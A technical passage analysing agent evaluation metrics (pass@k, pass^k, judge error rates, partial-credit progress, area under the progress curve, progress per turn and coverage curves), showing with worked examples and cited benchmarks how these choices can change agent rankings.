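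Training requires an estimate of how the expected maximum changes as the model changes (its gradient), and most of the later papers are about that. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives Walder and Karkhanis's gradient estimator differently, as a basis for learning from samples that an earlier version of the model produced. *RSPO* (2025) handles tied scores separately, because an approximation that ignores ties can be badly wrong when a grader gives only a few distinct scores. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods and finds that they pursue the same objective but center and scale the training signal differently. An evaluator needs only the expected maximum, not its gradient, and can use the formula above.

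### Grading errors under a maximum

A small rate of grading errors can change a maximum much more than it changes a mean. Suppose a task is impossible for an agent, and the judge wrongly passes 2% of failed trials. The agent's measured success rate is 2%, close to the true value of zero. But the chance that the judge passes at least one of 20 trials is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Across a benchmark, pass@20 would credit the agent with about a third of the tasks it cannot do.

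A judge that wrongly fails trials lowers pass^k, just as one that wrongly passes them raises pass@k. If an agent always succeeds and the judge wrongly fails 2% of its trials, the judge will record 20 successes out of 20 on only 67% of tasks.

| k | Impossible task, 2% wrong passes: pass@k | Perfect agent, 2% wrong failures: pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 8 | 15% | 85% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% |

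Pass@k is thus sensitive to wrong passes, and pass^k to wrong failures. On a task that the agent usually solves, wrong failures have little effect on pass@k because the judge would have to reject every success. Wrong passes likewise have little effect on pass^k when the agent usually fails the task.

Partial credit gives the judge more chances to make mistakes, because it judges each subgoal separately. If an agent achieves none of a task's five subgoals and the judge wrongly credits each one 2% of the time, mean progress is 0.02, but best-of-20 progress averages 0.19. Pass@20 with a threshold of 1 stays almost zero, since the judge would have to make five mistakes in one trial. But if the agent reliably achieves every subgoal except the last, one mistake is enough for a pass, and pass@20 is again 33%.

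These calculations assume that the judge errs independently from trial to trial. If so, grading each trial three times and taking the majority verdict reduces a 2% error rate to about 0.12%, and the impossible task then passes within 20 trials only about 2% of the time. Chong and colleagues use majority votes for this reason. But a vote cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, for example because a grading note is ambiguous. If such a mistake affects all trials of a task equally, it does not build up over 20 trials, but it gives the task a wrong score under every metric.

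### How well judges agree with people

Chong and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with human raters in eight small tests of 27 to 42 subgoals each, covering two benchmarks and agents built on four models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The researchers counted every subgoal that the human rater called "ambiguous" as agreement with the judge, which can only have raised these figures.

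The two lowest kappa values, 0.60 and 0.71, came from the agent built on GPT-4.1, the same model as the judge. The judge may have been lenient toward output like its own. The low values may also be a side effect of the measure, since kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same, and this was one of the stronger agents.

Kappa also combines wrong passes and wrong failures, but an evaluator who reports a maximum needs to know the rate of wrong passes separately. These tests are too small to show that this rate is as low as 2%. Even if a judge made no mistakes on 40 failed subgoals, a true error rate of 7% would remain plausible, and at that rate an impossible task would pass at least once in 20 trials about 75% of the time.

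Larger samples can hide errors too, if the errors fall in a few important items. Ye and colleagues found that their judges gave exactly the same score as people on 95% of 300 open-ended items. They then gave a language-model judge the transcripts of more than 2,000 trials, along with the source code of their graders, and asked it to do all the grading. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the coded rules had caught. Human reviewers, who did not know which system had flagged what, agreed with the coded rules in all 12 cases. When the judge was also given the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The judge could read the rules but did not apply them reliably, so it makes sense to check subgoals with code where possible.

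### What a share of subgoals leaves out

Even with perfect grading, the share of subgoals achieved may be a poor guide to how useful a trial was. One of Chong and colleagues' tasks asks the agent which city the user is in, on a phone in low battery mode. It has seven grading notes:

- Make sure that low battery mode is off
- Turn on WiFi
- Turn on WiFi after making sure that low battery mode is off
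- Turn on location services
- Turn on location services after making sure that low battery mode is off
- Look up the current location
- Tell the user that they are in Cupertino

An agent that does everything except answer the question scores 6/7, or 0.86, even though the user gets no answer. The notes have equal weights, so answering the question counts no more than turning on WiFi. The notes also overlap. An agent that never turns on WiFi also fails the note about order, so it loses two points for one omission.

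When subgoals depend on each other, one mistake can lead to several. In one airline trial, the agent made up a payment of $2,613, more than the flight cost. This kept it from making the booking, and three more errors followed. An equally serious mistake near the end of a task would have reduced progress much less. Mean progress therefore depends partly on when an agent tends to go wrong, not just how often.

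The number of subgoals also varies by task. A currency conversion task in the same dataset has only one grading note, so its progress is always 0 or 1. On a benchmark that mixes such tasks with longer ones, average progress combines success rate and partial credit.

An agent that often fails at the last step can average more progress than another agent but complete fewer tasks. On AgentBoard's database-query tasks, CodeLlama-34b averaged 60.0% progress and CodeLlama-13b 52.5%, but the larger model completed only 13.3% of the tasks and the smaller one 25.0%. Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" command. They regard this as a quirk of the agent and a reason to prefer progress, which it affects less. That is reasonable for a researcher comparing how well the models understand databases, but someone who needs the agent to return an answer has more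 reason to trust the success rate.

Weights can address some of these problems. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent must notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people called Zhang. An agent that picks one without asking breaks a safety rule and scores zero, however well it handled the rest. Nine of 14 models scored zero in all three trials. But someone has to choose the weights. Two reviewers found that the graded items covered the key conditions for success in 96% of 180 sampled tasks, and the remaining problems typically involved unclear boundaries for partial credit or criteria of uncertain scope.

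Finally, progress scores become less useful as agents improve. They were designed for agents that almost never finished a task. When agents finish most tasks, their scores cluster near 1, and best-of-k progress reaches 1 first because it needs only one complete trial. On the easy airline tasks of Chong and colleagues, most agents had a best-of-20 progress of 1.00, so the metric could not rank them against each other. Their mean progress still differed, though it was also close to 1 for the strongest agents.

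### Where to set the pass threshold

An evaluator who turns partial credit back into success or failure must choose a passing score. Claw-Eval's threshold of 0.75 is more lenient than it sounds. Completion makes up 80% of a trial's score, and recovery from injected tool errors makes up the other 20%. Claw-Eval injected no errors in its main experiments, and its formula then awards the full 20%, so a trial that broke no safety rule could pass with a completion score of about 0.69.

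They tested whether the threshold affects the ranking by calculating Pass^3 again at six other thresholds, using the same trials. They compared each new ranking with the one at 0.75 using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models change order. Their 14 models form 91 pairs, so the correlations convert into numbers of pairs:

| Threshold | Kendall correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | Pairs in a different order (of 91) |
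|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 12 |

Ye and colleagues describe the ranking as stable near 0.75, which is fair for the overall order. But every ranking in the table uses the same trials, so the change in threshold alone moved these pairs. When two agents are close on Pass^3, a slightly stricter definition of success could swap them.

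The average score has no threshold, so it avoids this problem, but it still depends on the weights. Reducing the weight of completion from 80% to 50% changed the order of about 3 pairs on the average score and about 10 on Pass^3.

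## Area under the progress curve and progress per turn

Final progress does not show how long an agent took to get there. An agent that books a flight in two turns and one that needs twelve can both end with a progress of 1. Chong and colleagues therefore add the area under the progress curve (AUC) and progress per turn (PPT), which both depend on speed.

### From a progress curve to an area

After each turn t, a judge decides which subgoals the agent has achieved so far, and the fraction achieved is the progress p(t). The evaluator chooses a horizon T, the number of turns over which to measure every trial. Chong and colleagues use 15 turns for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 8 for ToolSandbox, a set of phone-assistant tasks such as sending messages and finding reminders.

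If a conversation ends before turn T, the evaluator repeats its last progress value up to turn T (padding). Straight lines then join the points, and the evaluator measures the area under them from turn 1 to turn T. The largest possible area is T − 1, for an agent that completes the task in the first turn. Dividing by it puts the score between 0 and 1:

- AUC = [p(1)/2 + p(2) + … + p(T − 1) + p(T)/2] / (T − 1)

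Suppose an agent achieves half of its subgoals in the first turn and the rest in the second, with T = 15. The area is 0.75 from turn 1 to turn 2, and 13 from turn 2 to turn 15, so the AUC is 13.75/14, or 0.982.

Chong and colleagues report this score for an agent built on gpt-4o-mini, on an airline task they call sample 8. Their simulated user was an "expert" who gives complete and precise information. An agent built on mistral-nemo completed the same task in its first turn and scored 1.0.

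The formula in their paper does not produce these numbers. It gives the area from turn 0 to turn T, with a progress of 0 at turn 0 and no division. Because the curve is a straight line from turn 0 to turn 1, even a perfect agent loses half a turn of area there, so dividing by 15 would give mistral-nemo 0.967 and gpt-4o-mini 0.933. SAP, the software company that employs most of the team, released code that starts at turn 1 and divides by T − 1, which gives 1.0 and 0.982 (*Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.auc*). The code's documentation still shows the integral from 0.

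AUC can also be calculated one subgoal at a time. A subgoal achieved in the first turn gets a credit of 1, one achieved in a later turn t gets (T − t + 0.5)/(T − 1), and one never achieved gets 0. AUC is the average of these credits.

| Turn in which the agent achieves the subgoal | Credit with T = 8 | Credit with T = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
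| 15 | – | 0.04 |

After the second turn, each turn of delay removes 1/7 of a subgoal's full credit when T = 8 and 1/14 when T = 15. A subgoal achieved in the last turn gets almost no credit, even if it is the one the user cared about.

### When an achieved subgoal comes undone

SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.progress* never rejudges a subgoal once the judge has passed it, which enforces the assumption that achieved subgoals stay achieved.

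Some tasks need this rule. One ToolSandbox task asks the agent to change two contacts from "friend" to "enemy" and then back. The last step reverses the earlier ones, so an evaluator who checked every subgoal against the final contact list would take credit away from an agent that did everything right.

The rule fails when the agent undoes its work by mistake. Suppose an agent books the right flight in turn 3, which completes the task, and accidentally cancels it in turn 5. Its progress stays at 1 and its AUC with T = 15 is 0.89, but the customer has no flight. Adding a subgoal such as "the reservation still exists at the end" would not help, because the judge could pass it in turn 3 and would not check it again. The evaluator needs a separate check of the final state.

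The rule also makes wrong passes permanent. Because the judge checks every remaining subgoal after every turn, wrong passes accumulate over turns, just as they accumulate over trials when a metric takes the maximum. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing a subgoal at each check, a subgoal that the agent never achieves has a 26% chance of passing within 15 turns. A wrong failure usually matters less, because the judge can correct it one turn later.

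Other evaluations have a better reason to keep the best score so far. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a language model chooses which candidates to test, and the curve shows the best candidate found by each step. A later, worse candidate does no harm because the researcher still has the earlier one, whereas a customer whose flight the agent has cancelled cannot go back to an earlier turn.

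### Progress per turn

PPT adds up the increases in progress from turn to turn and divides by the number of turns. Let s be the first turn at which a trial reaches its final progress. (Chong and colleagues write T for this number as well as for the horizon.) With p(0) = 0, the intermediate values cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum:

- PPT = [(p(1) − p(0)) + (p(2) − p(1)) + … + (p(s) − p(s − 1))] / s = p(s)/s

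Progress per turn (PPT) depends only on the final progress and the turn in which the agent reached it. An agent that achieves half of its subgoals in turn 1 and the rest in turn 4 has the same PPT, 0.25, as one that achieves all of them in turn 4.

PPT doesn't count turns after s. SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.ppt* divides the trial's highest progress by the number of the first turn that reached it. An agent that finishes in two turns and then continues the conversation for ten more therefore gets the same PPT as one that stops after those two turns. Both also get the same AUC, because padding the shorter trial gives the same curve as ten turns without progress.

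More seriously, extra progress can lower an agent's PPT, though it can never lower its AUC. An agent that completes 80% of a task in the first turn has a PPT of 0.80. If it completes the rest in the second turn, its PPT drops to 0.50. PPT falls whenever the extra progress comes more slowly than the agent's average so far, which is common if the easy subgoals come first.

Sample 8 shows how much this matters. When the simulated user was a "non-expert" who gives vague and incomplete instructions, mistral-nemo had a PPT of 0.25 and gpt-4o-mini had 0.125. Their AUCs were in the opposite order, at 0.482 and 0.714. Chong and colleagues do not list the progress values behind these scores, but the following reconstruction matches all four numbers:

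| Agent | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turns 3–7 | Turns 8–15 | AUC | PPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-nemo | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.75/14 = 0.482 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10/14 = 0.714 | 1/8 = 0.125 |

If each agent's two scores come from a single trial, no other curve fits mistral-nemo's scores. For gpt-4o-mini, other curves could give the same area if the task had four or more subgoals.

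On this reconstruction, mistral-nemo did half the task in two turns and got no further, while gpt-4o-mini did all of it in eight. PPT gives the unfinished attempt twice the score, and gpt-4o-mini would have had to finish in four turns to match it. PPT can therefore reward an agent for stopping early, so a high score means little unless final progress is also reported.

Chong and colleagues find the same disagreement between these two agents across the easy airline tasks. They suggest this is because gpt-4o-mini made faster progress at first and then leveled off. On sample 8, the reconstruction points to the opposite, that gpt-4o-mini was slower but went further.

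### The best AUC and the best PPT of k trials

MaxAUC@k and MaxPPT@k are the highest AUC and the highest PPT among k trials of a task, averaged over tasks. An evaluator with more than k trials could estimate these metrics by replacing progress with AUC or PPT in the sorted-score formula for best-of-k progress.

An agent's MaxAUC@k and MaxPPT@k can come from different trials. Suppose the two curves in the table above belonged to two trials of one agent. Its MaxAUC@2 would be 0.714, from the slow, complete trial, and its MaxPPT@2 would be 0.25, from the quick, unfinished one. Its best-of-2 progress would be 1. Neither trial finished the task at a rate of 0.25 per turn, though the three scores together could suggest that one did.

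The trial with the highest AUC may not be the one that made the most progress. With T = 15, a trial that reaches 0.8 in the first turn and makes no further progress has an AUC of 0.80. A trial that completes the whole task in turn 8 has an AUC of 0.54. If an agent ran these two trials, MaxAUC@2 would come from the one that failed the task, even though the other completed it. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing one trial per task, such as the one with the most progress, and reporting all three values for that trial.

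Averaging over trials also avoids the problem and makes it possible to measure the spread. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's consistency by the coefficient of variation of its AUC, which is the standard deviation across repeated runs divided by the mean. When they trained agents to behave more consistently, this measure fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 30.9% on τ²-bench and 50.5% on ToolSandbox.

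Final progress rose in all eight combinations, so the mean AUC may have risen too, which would lower the coefficient even if the spread stayed the same. The standard deviation and the mean are easier to interpret separately. A low coefficient also doesn't show that an agent succeeds, because an agent that makes equally little progress in every run has a low coefficient too.

### How the horizon can reverse a ranking

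The choice of T can decide which of two agents has the higher AUC, even when their trials stay exactly the same. Suppose agent C achieves 80% of its subgoals in the first turn and never gets any further. Agent D achieves nothing for three turns, then completes the whole task in turn 4. C's AUC is 0.80 for every horizon. D's is (T − 3.5)/(T − 1) for any horizon of at least 4 turns:

| Horizon T | C | D |
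|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The two scores would be equal at T = 13.5. C leads at the horizon Chong and colleagues use for ToolSandbox, and D leads at the one they use for τ²-bench.

The reconstructed trials of sample 8 behave in the same way. With T = 15, gpt-4o-mini's AUC is well above mistral-nemo's. With T = 8, gpt-4o-mini's AUC would be 0.43 and mistral-nemo's 0.46, because gpt-4o-mini would complete the task only in the last turn.

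As T grows, the first few turns make up less of the total and AUC approaches final progress, so speed affects AUC much more when T is small. The evaluator should therefore justify the choice of T, for example by how many turns a customer would tolerate, and report it with the score. SAP's released code uses 20 turns by default. Recalculating gpt-4o-mini's non-expert trial with that default would raise its AUC from 0.71 to 0.79.

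Smaller choices matter when two agents are close. With T = 15, each of these methods is a reasonable way to measure the area, but they do not agree on the order of C and D:

| Method | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, turns 1 to 15, divided by 14 (released code) | 0.800 | 0.821 |
| Straight lines, turns 0 to 15, divided by 15 (printed formula, scaled) | 0.773 | 0.767 |
| Steps instead of straight lines, turns 1 to 15, divided by 14 | 0.800 | 0.786 |

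D gets credit for half a turn before it has achieved anything if the curve is drawn with straight lines, but not if it is drawn with steps. C loses half a turn of its early progress if the curve starts from turn 0.

Some evaluations set the horizon from the agents' own runs. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) draws the progress curve as a step function rather than with straight lines, and sets each task's horizon to the largest number of steps taken in any of the compared settings. Adding one slow agent could therefore change the order of two others. If C and D were the only agents and the longer of their trials lasted 8 turns, C would lead. Adding a third agent that took 20 turns would extend the horizon to 20 and put D ahead.

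Recalculating AUC with a longer horizon doesn't show what the agent would achieve with more time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training tasks for another model, and the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for it. Raising the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes raised the score of an agent built on kimi-k3 from 0.184 to 0.541. It also changed which of three groups of tasks the agent did best on. The agent used the extra time to run the other model on its drafts and adjust them. Padding a 45-minute trial to 180 minutes would have missed this improvement, because it adds no progress after the first 45 minutes.

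### Padding and scaling in other evaluations

That assumption is reasonable when an agent ends the conversation because it thinks it has finished, but much weaker when a crash or timeout cuts the trial short. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) calculates an area over training updates instead of turns, to show how fast a model learns. It marks a run that has not reached the end of the measured period as pending and does not extend its curve. An evaluator could treat interrupted conversations the same way, or rerun them.

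Leaving out padding creates another problem. *SkillGen* (2025) divides the area under the progress curve by the total number of steps. If that means the length of each individual trial, an agent can raise its score by continuing after it completes the task. Agent D, which completes the task in turn 4, has an AUC of 0.17 if its curve ends there and 0.82 if it keeps talking until turn 15.

*TIDE* (2026) applies the same idea to pass/fail results. Its metric, "Area Under Variation" (AUV), is the area under a curve that shows the share of tasks an agent has solved by each turn. This equals the average of the individual tasks' areas, because averaging curves and measuring areas can happen in either order. (The same is not true of MaxAUC@k, since the best trial has to be chosen separately for each task.)

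Dividing AUV by the success rate shows roughly how quickly an agent solved the tasks it completed. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7%, but their AUVs were 59.0 and 62.9. The average solved task took DeepSeek about 27% of the allowed turns and Gemini about 22%. On block-stacking puzzles, Ministral-3-14B solved 72% and Phi-4 solved 56%, but Phi-4 had the higher AUV, 41.2 against 39.0, because it needed only about a quarter of the allowed turns for an average solved puzzle, while Ministral needed nearly half. With a high enough turn limit, Ministral would lead on both measures.

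Dividing areas by a number can change a ranking only if that number differs between tasks. The biochemical study rescales each dataset so that random choice scores 0 and the best statistical model scores 1. If the best statistical model beats random choice by an area of only 0.02, a difference of 0.01 between two language models becomes 0.5. If it beats random choice by 0.20, the same difference becomes 0.05. The average therefore depends most on the datasets where the best statistical model beat random choice by the least.

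### Should early progress earn more?

AUC is the agent's expected progress if the conversation stops at a moment chosen uniformly at random between turn 1 and turn T. AUC therefore suits a search that the user may stop at any time and whose partial results are useful.

Chong and colleagues make a different argument for AUC, which is that early progress helps an agent succeed later. In navigation, finding the right room early prevents confusion, and in web browsing, finding relevant results early narrows the search. But final progress already reflects any such benefit. AUC counts it a second time, which only makes sense if speed has value of its own.

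Their argument against AUC involves subtasks that an agent can do in any order. Suppose a trip requires a flight, with four subgoals, and a hotel, with one, and each booking takes three turns. An agent that books the flight first reaches 0.8 progress in turn 3 and 1 in turn 6. An agent that books the hotel first reaches 0.2 in turn 3 and 1 in turn 6. With T = 15, their AUCs are 0.85 and 0.72, although both agents complete the same bookings in six turns. PPT is the better metric here because it is 0.17 for both.

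AUC can also penalize an agent for asking questions before it acts. In one ToolSandbox task, a non-expert user wants to know what their upcoming reminder is. There are four grading notes:

- Get the current time
- Search the reminders
- Search them after getting the time
- Tell the user that the reminder is to buy a navy bathing dress

An agent built on gpt-5 first asked for the user's time zone and whether they wanted all the day's reminders or only the next one. It then asked for an account identifier, which the user didn't have, and found the reminder without it. An agent built on mistral-nemo searched immediately and told the user there was nothing for today. When the user suggested trying tomorrow, it found nothing then either. It found the reminder only after the user suggested looking further ahead.

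Both agents had a PPT of 0.20, which means they completed the task in five turns, but mistral-nemo's AUC was 0.88 and gpt-5's was 0.61. With T = 8, a score of 0.88 is only possible if mistral-nemo satisfied three of the four notes in its first turn. It must have earned them for getting the time and searching in the right order, since it had not yet found the reminder. gpt-5 would score 0.61 if it satisfied three notes in turn 4 and the last in turn 5.

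Most of mistral-nemo's lead therefore came from a turn that gave the user no useful answer. Searching without asking first did little harm here because a search changes nothing and is easy to repeat. If the task had been to cancel a booking, asking first would have been much safer, but AUC would still have given a higher score to the agent that acted first. One of gpt-5's cautious questions, however, turned out to be unnecessary.

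Chong and colleagues recommend PPT when early progress matters less. PPT treats the two agents equally in this case, but it penalizes a question that adds a turn. An agent that completes a task in two turns has a PPT of 0.50, and a useful question that adds a third turn would reduce this to 0.33. Its AUC with T = 15 would fall by only 0.07 if the question delayed all progress by one turn. Neither metric distinguishes a question that prevents a mistake from one that wastes the user's time.

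### Turns, steps, tokens, time or cost

A turn is a natural unit for a customer, who has to read and answer each message. It is a poor measure of the agent's work, because an agent may make one tool call in a turn or twenty. An agent can therefore improve its AUC by doing more within each turn, even if the customer waits longer and the operator pays more.

The *Failure Recovery* study calculates one area over the agent's steps and another over its running time. Using both can distinguish an agent that takes many quick steps from one that takes a few slow ones. Running time is closest to what a waiting customer notices, but it also depends on hardware and server load, so readers can't infer much about two agents from a difference in the time-based area unless both ran under similar conditions.

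A token axis reflects the amount of computation more closely, but it depends on which tokens the evaluator counts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which tests agents on open-ended programming and research problems with a target budget of 100 million tokens per task, includes input cached from earlier requests. Late turns can therefore use far more tokens than early ones. If every turn adds the same amount of text and the model rereads the whole conversation each time, 15 turns use 3.3 times as many tokens as 8 turns. A token axis would then give more weight than a turn axis to what an agent achieves late in a conversation.

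The scale of the token axis also affects the area under the curve. *When Agents Slow Down* uses a logarithmic axis, on which going from 1 million to 2 million tokens takes up as much space as going from 50 million to 100 million. It notes that switching between two ways of counting tokens only shifts a curve sideways on this axis. That shift would still generally change the area between two fixed limits, so a ranking by area could depend on the counting method.

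*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) calculates an area of this kind, the "Anytime Index", from the quality of the best answer a model has reached at each token budget. The area starts at the smallest budget tested, not at zero, so a model that gives a good answer within that budget gets full credit for it, regardless of how many tokens it used.

Cost weights input and output tokens by price. The *Failure Recovery* study prices input tokens at $1 per million and output tokens at $4 per million, so an agent that writes a lot costs more than one that mostly reads. A different price list could reverse the order of two such agents without any new trials.

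*AgentBalance* (2025), a method for designing teams of agents on a limited budget, reports separate areas under the curve for token cost and delay. Each point on its curves shows how well a system performs at a particular budget, not how far a single trial has progressed, so the area measures performance across a range of budgets. In *SWE-Effi*, Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) likewise re-evaluate coding agents under limited resources, because leaderboards such as SWE-bench rank them by accuracy alone. An operator who can choose the budget needs a curve over budgets, while AUC over turns is more relevant to a customer in the middle of a conversation.

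## Why the metrics can put agents in different orders

Take three new agents, A, B and C, and a benchmark of 20 tasks. Agent A has a 50% chance of success on every task. Agent B always solves 11 of the tasks (55%) and never solves the rest. Agent C always solves 8 (40%) and never solves the rest. With k = 5, the three pass metrics give three different orders:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
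|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Order | B, A, C | A, B, C | B, C, A |

These scores are calculated from the true probabilities, so more trials would not remove the disagreement. B scores higher than C on every metric, so the rankings differ only in where A falls.

### How the spread of p affects each metric

On a single task, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k always rank agents in the same order, because all three rise with p, the agent's probability of success on one run. They can disagree only when averaged over several tasks, because pass@1 then depends only on the average of p, while pass@k and pass^k also depend on how p varies between tasks.

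Suppose an agent has p = 0.5 on two tasks, and a change to its prompt moves p to 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other. Average pass@1 stays at 0.50. Average pass@5 falls from 0.97 to 0.84, because the chance of at least one success in five attempts rises only from 0.97 to 1.00 on the improved task but falls from 0.97 to 0.67 on the other. Average pass^5 rises from 0.03 to 0.16, because the chance that all five attempts succeed rises from 0.03 to 0.33 on the improved task and falls only from 0.03 to about 0 on the other.

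This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The average of a concave function's values (its graph curves downward) is never higher than its value at the average input, and for a convex function (its graph curves upward) it is never lower. For k above 1, 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave and p^k is convex, so spreading p out across tasks while pass@1 stays fixed lowers pass@k and raises pass^k.

The inequality also limits how far the metrics can move apart. If an agent's pass@1 is m:

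- pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k
- pass^k lies between m^k and m

Pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when p is the same on every task, as for Agent A. Both equal m when every p is 0 or 1, as for B and C.

These limits sometimes rule out a reversal from pass@1 alone. An agent with a pass@1 of 0.50 has a pass@2 of at most 0.75, so it cannot overtake an agent on pass@2 whose pass@1 is above 0.75. On pass^2, it cannot overtake an agent whose pass@1 is above 0.71. With k = 5, these two thresholds rise to 0.97 and 0.87, so pass@1 rules out very few reversals.

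When k = 2, the chance of at least one success and the chance of two successes add up to 2p for any p, so pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1. If two agents tie on pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 therefore has the lower pass^2, by the same amount.

*IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, reports such a reversal among language models answering questions. On its Chinese reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest pass@1 of four models (0.379) but the highest pass@5 (0.652). Qwen3-8B rose only from 0.502 at pass@1 to 0.521 at pass@5. Its five answers were all right or all wrong on 95.0% of the questions, compared with 43.6% for Llama.

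Pass^5, which *IndustrialKnowEval* does not report, can also be calculated from those percentages. It is the share of questions with five matching answers minus the share never answered correctly, which is 1 minus pass@5. Whether the percentages cover the Chinese questions, the English ones or both, they imply a pass^5 of 9% to 19% for Llama and at least 47% for each of the other models. Llama therefore ranks last on pass@1, first on pass@5 and last on pass^5.

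### The coverage curve

The coverage curve shows how an agent's success probability p varies across tasks, which a single average hides. For every threshold τ from 0 to 1, Cover@τ is the share of tasks on which p is at least τ. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues define it in *Beyond Pass@k* and describe the curve's height at low τ as breadth and its height at high τ as depth.

Agent A has the most breadth, with a curve that stays at 1 up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to 0. Agent B has the most depth, with a curve that is flat at 0.55 for any τ above 0. Agent C's curve is flat at 0.40 over the same range.

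All three pass metrics are weighted averages of this curve. To see why, we can model each trial as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if the number is no higher than the task's p. At least one of k trials then succeeds if the smallest of the k numbers is no higher than p, and all k succeed if the largest is.

The smallest number is above τ with probability (1 − τ)^k, since all k numbers must be above τ. The rate at which this falls as τ increases is k(1 − τ)^(k − 1), which is the probability density of the smallest number. The largest number is below τ with probability τ^k, so its density is kτ^(k − 1). For any value τ of the deciding number, the share of tasks that pass is Cover@τ. Averaging over all possible values gives:

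- pass@1 = ∫ Cover@τ dτ
- pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) Cover@τ dτ
- pass^k = ∫ kτ^(k − 1) Cover@τ dτ

Each integral runs from 0 to 1. *Beyond Pass@k* proves the formulas for pass@1 and pass@k, and the same reasoning gives the formula for pass^k. Pass@1 weights all thresholds equally, so it is the area under the coverage curve. For Agent A, only thresholds up to 0.5 count, and the pass@5 weights from 0 to 0.5 add up to 1 − 0.5^5, or about 0.97.

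The weights move quickly toward one end as k increases:

| Metric | Weight on τ from 0 to 0.2 | From 0.2 to 0.8 | From 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| pass@5 | 67% | 33% | 0.03% |
| pass@20 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| pass^5 | 0.03% | 33% | 67% |
| pass^20 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Two agents that differ only on tasks they solve more than 80% of the time have almost the same pass@5. The same is true of pass^5 if they differ only on tasks they solve less than 20% of the time.

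Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks. The trained version's pass@1 was 4 to 15 percentage points higher in all five groups of tasks. Its estimated pass^20 was also higher, but its pass@20 was almost the same. We would expect this pattern from the weights if training raised p mainly on tasks the model could already sometimes solve. No ranking reversed, but an evaluator who reported only pass@20 would have seen almost no improvement.

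A measured coverage curve needs some caution because it uses observed success rates rather than true ones. With four trials per task, Agent A would fail every trial on about 6% of tasks and pass every trial on another 6%, so its curve would slope gradually instead of dropping at 0.5. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn of this bias in curves built from per-task averages. For programs trained to play video games, they recommend plotting individual run scores instead. That would not help with pass/fail trials, because every score is 0 or 1 and the curve would be a flat line at pass@1.

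### When one agent must lead on every metric

If one agent's coverage curve is never below another's, that agent scores at least as high on pass@1, pass@k and pass^k for every k, because the difference between the two agents' scores is a weighted average of the difference between their curves, with no negative weights. *Beyond Pass@k* proves this for pass@k, and the same argument works for pass^k. It also works for G-Pass@k, which requires at least j successes in k trials, because the weights are then the probability density of the jth smallest of k uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

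B's curve is above C's for every τ above 0, so none of these metrics can rank C ahead of B. A's curve crosses both of the others at τ = 0.5, so A can rank above or below either one, depending on the metric. Two pass metrics can rank a pair of agents in opposite orders only if the agents' curves cross.

When two agents' curves cross, pass@1 can hide how much they differ. *Beyond Pass@k* measures the area by which each agent's curve exceeds the other's. A's curve exceeds B's by 0.225 at low thresholds, and B's exceeds A's by 0.275 at high ones. The 0.05 gap in pass@1 is the difference between these two areas.

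If two curves cross only once, pass@1 also determines part of the ranking at larger k. Suppose the broader agent is ahead at low thresholds and the deeper agent at high ones. If the broader agent leads on pass@1, it leads on pass@k for every k, because a larger k only adds weight where it is already ahead. If the deeper agent leads on pass@1, it leads on pass^k for every k for the same reason. A leads C on pass@1, so only pass^k can reverse their order, which it does from k = 2. B leads A on pass@1, so only pass@k can reverse their order, also from k = 2.

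Curves that cross more than once allow a stranger result. Agents G and H have these success probabilities on three tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| H | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

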